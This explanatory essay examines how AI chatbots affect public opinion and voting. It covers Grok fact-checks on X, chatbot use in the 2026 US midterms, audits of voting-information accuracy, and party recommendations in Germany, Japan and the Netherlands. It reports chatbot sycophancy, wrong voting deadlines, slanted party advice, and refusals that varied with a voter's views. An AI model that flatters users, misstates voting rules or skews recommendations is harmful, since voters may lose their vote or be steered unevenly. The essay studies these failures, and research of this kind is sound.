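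Suppose that 70% of voters support a policy the elite favours today, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. Moving opinion by x points costs x² units. If the elite does nothing now, it has an even chance of later having to move opinion 20 points, from 70% to 50%, at a cost of 400, so its expected cost is 200. If it lowers support to 63% now, it spends 49 and has an even chance of spending another 169 to move the remaining 13 points, for an expected total of about 134. Eroding support for a policy it currently favours therefore cuts the elite's expected cost by a third.

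In Kunievsky's model, a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, and opinion reaches that split sooner when persuasion is easier. This holds even if the elite wants whatever policy is best for the public.

Competition can reverse the result. If a rival party will take power next year, an evenly divided public is easy for the rival to win over too. Suppose the rival would pay to move opinion by at most 15 points. The governing party can then protect its policy by pushing support above 65%. Cheaper persuasion can therefore make opinion either more divided or more uniform when two elites compete.

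Kunievsky's model assumes that opinion stays where an elite leaves it. In the persuasion experiments, the effects mostly faded within months, so a real party might have to keep spending to hold opinion in place. The model also assumes that technology can lower the cost of persuasion, but AI may lower it only a little if persuasion is expensive mainly because voters are unwilling to listen. Polarisation in the model means an even split on one policy, and the two sides could still get on well.

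*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 review by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez, argues that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They expect AI mostly to reinforce people's existing habits. They think it will matter most by helping groups and governments with few resources produce content and monitor people, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into AI systems. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion fits the review's argument, but Velez led that trial, so it is not independent support.

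### Chatbots as a force for agreement

Some writers expect AI to improve public opinion. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into those that push people's views of reality apart and those that draw them together. The printing press pushed them apart in sixteenth-century Europe, and social media does so today. American network television drew them together in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three similar newscasts.

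Matthews puts chatbots in the second group, because different companies train them on much the same material and the chatbots give most users roughly the same answer. His example is Grok, which Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many of Musk's conservative followers.

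The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, the columnist Chris Roper quotes Williams calling chatbots "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media took it away. Companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and highly partisan or false answers would damage the product. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams adds that a chatbot can politely address each user's particular doubts, which no mass medium could do. He calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots.

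This forecast can be true even if Cowen is right about demand. People who strongly want a false story will still find one, but those with only a mild preference for it may ask a chatbot because it is convenient and get an accurate answer. Cowen suggested in 2023 that language models might give people relatively objective answers. The main threat to the forecast is sycophancy, which Matthews says worries him most. He suspects that it mostly affects a minority of users after very long conversations, but the experiments on agreeable chatbots found it in short ones too.

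Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes an article that found some support for the forecast in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Surveys like this can't easily show that chatbots changed anyone's views, because people who already trust experts may be more likely to use chatbots.

### Asking Grok

X offers a better test, because its users publicly ask Grok whether other people's posts are true. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand analysed more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. The people asking Grok leaned Republican, and those asking Perplexity leaned Democratic.

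The two assistants agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. That is less agreement than Matthews's argument would suggest, although both assistants have since changed considerably. Wack and Warren report a later version of the study, in which professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. For many political claims, there may be no single expert verdict for chatbots to draw people towards.

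Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that AI fact-checks could be better than traditional methods at discouraging Republicans from sharing other Republicans' false claims.

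Wack and Warren studied which posts people doubt by collecting 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those true. When they had Perplexity check a sample, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. So people who ask for a fact-check seem about as likely to doubt something accurate as something false. When the post is accurate, an assistant can reassure them, which traditional fact-checkers seldom do.

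The obvious weakness is limited reach. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once and that its replies typically reached small audiences. A false post can have millions of readers, and very few of them will ask about it or see the answer someone else got. The theory of rational ignorance would predict this, even though asking takes a few seconds.

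AI can reach more of those readers if it writes corrections that appear under the post itself. On X, volunteers propose such corrections through Community Notes, which displays the ones that raters with opposing views find helpful. X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since July 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI program write 1,614 notes over three months and compared users' ratings of them with ratings of 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. These ratings measure whether users found a note helpful, which doesn't guarantee that it was correct.

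Even good notes often come too late or not at all. Studies cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that a note typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one. X displayed 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, partly because the AI could not start on a post until enough users had flagged it.

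Grok may also be displacing the volunteers behind Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou's finding that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than earlier trends would predict. Other changes at X might explain part of the decline. But if Grok caused it, the users who asked Grok got quick private answers, and fewer corrections appeared where other users would see them without asking.

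### When the experts are wrong

Moving people towards expert opinion makes their beliefs more accurate only when the experts are right. Williams acknowledges that experts are sometimes biased or mistaken, and that it could be dangerous if chatbots made opinion less varied. Errors that voters share also do not cancel out in a vote.

Cowen's column gives the example of the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Social media companies at first kept it off their platforms, but scientists and officials later debated it seriously. Cowen thinks the theory survived partly because misinformation was so plentiful, with both honest investigators and troublemakers keeping it in circulation. If most people had asked a chatbot that repeated the official view, fewer might have kept looking into the question. Matthews finds a similar fault in the television news he otherwise uses as a model. In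 1961, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South.

Chatbots can also absorb errors from sources with no expertise. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) lists the video among the cases Grok handled incorrectly. The researcher Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, a fact-checking network, that a falsehood repeated often enough in a model's data "will become a fact".

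A language model can take in millions of documents, so someone who plants the same false claim on thousands of websites may get it into the model's answers. The claim would then reach voters who asked a neutral question and had no wish to be deceived. Cowen's argument doesn't cover this danger, because he assumed that people choose what to read and have too little attention for more lies.

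## Use and accuracy of chatbots in recent elections

False or slanted answers can affect an election only if voters ask chatbots about it and act on what they read. Usage records and surveys from 2026 suggest that a small minority of Americans asked, although more did as a vote approached. Researchers who put voters' questions to chatbots found serious mistakes about how to vote and, in some countries, advice that favoured particular parties.

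### What people ask Claude

Free Systems reported that politics accounted for half a percent of sampled conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. The figure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a public dataset that sorts anonymised conversations by topic, month and state. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics. Business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business each accounted for more than 3.5%.

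Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than a fifth an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, a much lower share than for other subjects. These labels describe only what Claude wrote, so if someone asks for a comparison of two candidates and then votes for the one who sounds better, the conversation counts as analysis even though it helped them decide.

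Free Systems also measured how much an election increases interest in politics. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and eight of them had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both April and May. In those eight, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%. National news could have caused a rise everywhere, so Free Systems compared these states with 22 whose primaries came later, where the share barely changed. It estimated that a primary raised the share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

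With only eight states, chance could produce a difference of this size, but when Free Systems repeated the comparison for 210 topics, only two rose more in the states with May primaries. The estimate may be too low, because Google searches for "primary election" had already risen in those states in April. However, the data cover only Claude, which people use heavily for work, and don't separate questions about candidates from other political questions.

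Tax season had about twice as large an effect. Tax questions fell from 0.34% of conversations in April, when returns are due, to 0.14% in May. Filing a tax return is a private task with penalties for mistakes, so the larger effect seems to fit the idea that people seek more help when their own money is at stake. But most adults have to deal with a tax return, while far fewer vote in a primary. Even in Oregon, which had the highest turnout of the states with May primaries, about 37% of adults voted. The primaries may have prompted about as many extra conversations per participant as taxes did.

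### Who asks about elections

In October 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 American adults whether they were using chatbots to find information about the coming midterm elections. Only 8% were, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people.

| Purpose | Share of those using chatbots for election information |
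|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on issues | 76% |
| Checking claims about candidates or issues | 71% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% |
| Suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for | 40% |
| Registration, polling places or voting by mail | 40% |

These percentages come from only 427 people and have a margin of error of nearly six points. If they are about right, roughly 3% of American adults asked a chatbot for help deciding how to vote. The 40% in the table can be consistent with the 3% of Claude's political conversations that ended in advice, because Pew counted people rather than conversations. A voter who has ten conversations about other political questions and one about how to choose counts toward the 40%, but at most one of those eleven conversations ends in advice.

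Broader questions produce higher figures. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026) cites a survey in which one in five Americans said they asked ChatGPT about politics. Before the October 2025 Dutch election, researchers asked specifically about voting advice and found that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to seek it from AI, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

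Many more people read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. *AI and Elections*, a study by the American nonprofit States United, cites a finding that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results. Someone who looks up a candidate on Google may therefore get help from AI without choosing to.

The voters whom The Philadelphia Inquirer described used chatbots as nonpartisan researchers, in place of news coverage, voter guides or social media. The case for doing so is strongest in local races, where such sources may hardly exist and voters may otherwise guess, whereas voters in a presidential race have years of news to draw on. Scott Alexander's case for using Claude was mostly about local races. A reader who commented on the Free Systems analysis likewise used chatbots for county council elections and ballot questions that are "totally off the news cycle" for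 nearly everyone.

### Whether AI is reducing rational ignorance

About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 15% of those users were consulting one about the midterms two to three weeks before election day. Asking takes a minute or two and is usually free. Downs's theory predicts such low use, whereas if effort were the main thing keeping people from political information, more users should have asked.

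Other explanations are possible. Committed partisans may have had nothing left to decide, and some people don't trust chatbots or don't vote. Pew also finished its survey on October 18, before many voters had looked at their ballots, so use could have risen sharply in the last few days before the election, when people reach the contests they know nothing about.

The rise during the primaries shows that some people seek information even though their vote is very unlikely to matter. This fits the theory that voters care about other people. But more questions to Claude don't necessarily mean that voters know more, since those who asked it may previously have asked Google. Rikki Powers of Baltimore, for example, was already a diligent voter and used AI to do less research.

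AI reduces rational ignorance only if it informs people who would otherwise have known less. Researchers could look for such people by asking chatbot users what they did in the previous election and testing what they know about the current one, but the published surveys did neither.

### Mistakes about how to vote

Questions about registration and deadlines have definite answers, so researchers can mark a chatbot's answers right or wrong. Early results were poor. AI Democracy Projects (2024) had experts rate the answers of several models, and even the best, OpenAI's GPT-4, was inaccurate a fifth of the time.

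Later audits covered newer systems. States United questioned ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation, tested six models in English and Spanish for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger audit of seven products, which its founder presented in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The company Forum AI asked four chatbots about elections and other news, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

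| Systems and date | Questions | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Google AI, September and October 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| ChatGPT and Google AI, January and February 2026 | Voting, candidates and counting in three states | 0% |
| Four chatbots, published May 2026 | Elections in general | Nearly 36% had at least one factual error |
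| Six models, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% |
| Seven products, October 2026 | Voting logistics in contested races | 13.9% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions and standards differed. In early 2026, States United counted only false statements as errors, and by then Google was answering many election questions with only a list of links, which can't be false. ChatGPT also scored 0% for errors, but when asked who was running for governor, it left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. A voter who relied on ChatGPT's answer might never hear of the candidate who suited them best.

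De la Fuente and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They marked 12% of answers as wrong or outdated, and another 16% as incomplete because a voter who followed them could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were disputed, which made mistakes especially likely.

Accuracy varied widely between systems. In their test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI scored 61% to 66%. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for election day. Gardner reports that in the October audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong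 Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR reporting.

An audit may also miss safeguards that voters would see. De la Fuente and colleagues accessed five of their six models through developers' interfaces instead of the ordinary apps. Claude's app shows a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with accurate local information. Careful voters can check a deadline there, even though the banner doesn't correct a wrong one in the answer below it.

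The models handled false rumours much better than practical details. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about matters such as voting by non-citizens or tampering with voting machines, no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. Many published fact-checks cover rumours of this kind, while a new deadline may appear on only a few official pages.

Complete voter guides are even harder, because the chatbot first has to work out which contests are on the ballot. The Washington Post generated 3,000 such guides in October 2026. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address in 48% of cases. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they identified the right one in only about 41% of cases. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the first figure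 a "nearly 48-percent error rate", but it doesn't include the cases where the chatbots named the wrong district. Much of the false information in the guides came from other AI-generated websites.

Voters often discover their mistakes about procedure, unlike most voting mistakes. Someone who turns up a day late learns that the advice was wrong, but too late to vote in that election. The damage in 2026 was probably small. About 3% of adults asked chatbots about voting procedures, and Gardner reports that 5.9% of answers to such questions could mislead a voter. If each person had relied on one answer without checking it, about two adults in a thousand would have been at risk.

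Lost votes change a result only if they come mainly from one side, and chatbot errors may affect some voters more than others. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. In Gardner's audit, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If Spanish speakers in a district favour one party, that party could lose more votes.

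### Recommendations that favour some parties

A chatbot can state every fact correctly and still recommend one party too often. Researchers check for this by comparing its recommendations with those of a voting advice application, or with those of a simple formula that also matches voters to parties.

In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established Dutch voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. The chatbots seem to have identified whether a voter was on the left or the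 right, then picked the most prominent party on that side. This would have poorly served voters whose views matched a small Christian or liberal party.

A German study suggests that such advice can help most voters individually while distorting the overall vote. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended parties to 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and answered a survey afterwards. They had stated their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy on a scale from 1 to 11, and the importance of each issue on a scale from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza then measured how badly each party fitted each voter:

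mismatch = the sum, over the three issues, of importance × distance between voter and party

If a voter rates the importance of immigration at 5 out of 5 and taxes at 1 out of 5, a two-point gap between the voter and a party adds 10 to the mismatch on immigration but only 2 on taxes. The party positions came from a survey of political scientists.

In just over half of cases, Gemini recommended a party that was a better match for the person than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party in just over a third of cases and a worse match in about 12%. The average improvement was equivalent to moving 1.5 points closer to the party on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, so the voters to whom Downs's argument best applies would benefit most from asking a chatbot.

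The study overstates the benefit in one respect, because it scored the advice on the same three issues that Gemini considered. Someone who chose a party for its leader or its education policy counts as poorly matched. It is also unclear whether Gemini received people's actual votes. Atkinson and Saproza write that it received only voters' preferences and priorities, but they also list the party each person had chosen in the uploaded data. If Gemini had that information, it may have recommended the party a person had voted for more often than it otherwise would have.

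The advice strongly favoured the far-right AfD. Just under 15% of these voters had chosen it, and it was the best match for about 19%, but Gemini recommended it to 29%. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whose best match was the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP. If everyone had followed the advice, the AfD's share would have been about 10 points above the share of voters it matched best, instead of about 4 points below. Most individual votes would have fitted the voters' views at least as well as before, but the AfD's total would have fitted the electorate's views less well. The totals for the CDU/CSU, Social Democrats and Greens would have been close to their actual shares, so the study doesn't establish that the whole result would have been worse.

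### The same slant in several models

Chatbots in Japan leaned the same way, so their effects were less likely to cancel out than if they had leaned in different directions. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of the campaign for the February 2026 election. It used 36,300 queries from invented voters who differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a town or the country. All of these voters asked which of 11 parties to support, and most stated a view on one of 12 issues.

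The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to invented voters with left-wing views on security and the constitution. Opposing a constitutional amendment, for example, raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held much the same position. Four more powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in March.

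The models' recommendations did not lean left in general. When the voter expressed no political view, three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democrats between 41% and 50% of the time, and four recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time.

Suppose 900 voters care only about the constitution, and three parties suit them equally well. If they choose at random, each party gets about 300 votes. If they all ask a chatbot, the Communist Party may get nearly all 900. None of them has received bad advice on the constitution, but the other two parties may lose their seats. By contrast, if 900 shoppers all buy the same one of three equally good washing machines, each still has a good washing machine.

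Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models can access. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper on an open website, which was among the models' most cited sources. Japan's major news publishers, by contrast, have tried to block AI companies' software from their sites. Some models also labelled parties' own pages as news when asked to classify them. However, the version of xAI's Grok that searched only the web cited Nikkei, a business newspaper, about twice as often as the Communist Party's site, and it still recommended the Communists to left-wing voters. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If it is right, other parties can win more recommendations by making their websites easier for AI to read.

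The chatbots' political slant differed between the three countries. They favoured a far-right party in Germany, the Communists in Japan, and one party from each side in the Netherlands. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have favoured the AfD because its training data mentioned the party so often, but that can't explain why models in Japan preferred one small left-wing party to others. Because chatbots vary so much in accuracy, a voter who suspects that one has given the wrong deadline can check with another. But a left-wing voter in Japan would probably have got the same advice from a second chatbot, because the models' errors were correlated.

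### Chatbots that decline to advise

An official of the Dutch authority told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, as they already refuse to help people make improvised weapons. That would remove an obvious source of slant, but it would also take help away from the uninterested voters who gained most in the German study.

Refusals can also vary with a voter's views. In Japan, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party in 20.2% of cases overall, but in about 38% when the voter held right-wing views on foreign workers.

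In the United States, chatbots often avoid a direct recommendation at first. When Hall asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional election in Florida, it declined to choose, explained what was on the ballot, and offered to compare the parties with his values. Hall complains that it then repeated the candidates' claims without checking them. If a candidate said he cared about affordability, the chatbot reported that he did, without looking at his voting record. Chatbots can also recommend candidates when pressed. Bot Mutiny reports that NPR tested five chatbots shortly before the midterms and got lists of candidates to vote for from four.

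### Why no audit shows a worse result

An audit of a chatbot's answers doesn't measure their effect on an election. To show that chatbots made a collective decision worse, researchers would have to establish how many voters asked one, how many followed the answer, and how those people would have voted otherwise. They would also have to show that the changed votes altered the result and that the new result served the public less well.

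Only the first of these numbers is even roughly known, and it is small in the United States. If 3% of voters ask a chatbot how to choose, and its slant moves one in ten of them to the same party, that party gains 0.3% of the vote. A shift of that size decides only very close elections. But use will probably grow, and it may already be higher where chatbots recommend parties more freely.

Election results alone can't show whether chatbots swayed voters either. The Japanese Communist Party held only about 0.9% of lower-house seats after the 2026 election, but nobody knows whether it would have done worse without the chatbots. In the Netherlands, both parties that chatbots favoured lost seats in 2025, but there are many possible reasons for this.

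Older research has the same gap. During the 2024 American campaign, a team that included researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected about 16 million responses from language models. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* lists the effects on users among the questions left for later. Gardner's organisation planned to publish a final report on the 2026 midterms with more than 300,000 answers, which would show more of what chatbots said but not how people voted. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have linked chatbot use to the midterm results.

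Researchers could better measure how chatbots affect votes by randomly encouraging some voters to consult one before they fill in their ballots, then comparing their choices with those of other voters. Local contests would suit such a study best, because few people have firm opinions about them and a few hundred votes can decide them. Audits of chatbots have also covered local contests least. Most have covered national, congressional and statewide races, so they would have missed the false statement about abstaining in Claude's advice on Measure A.
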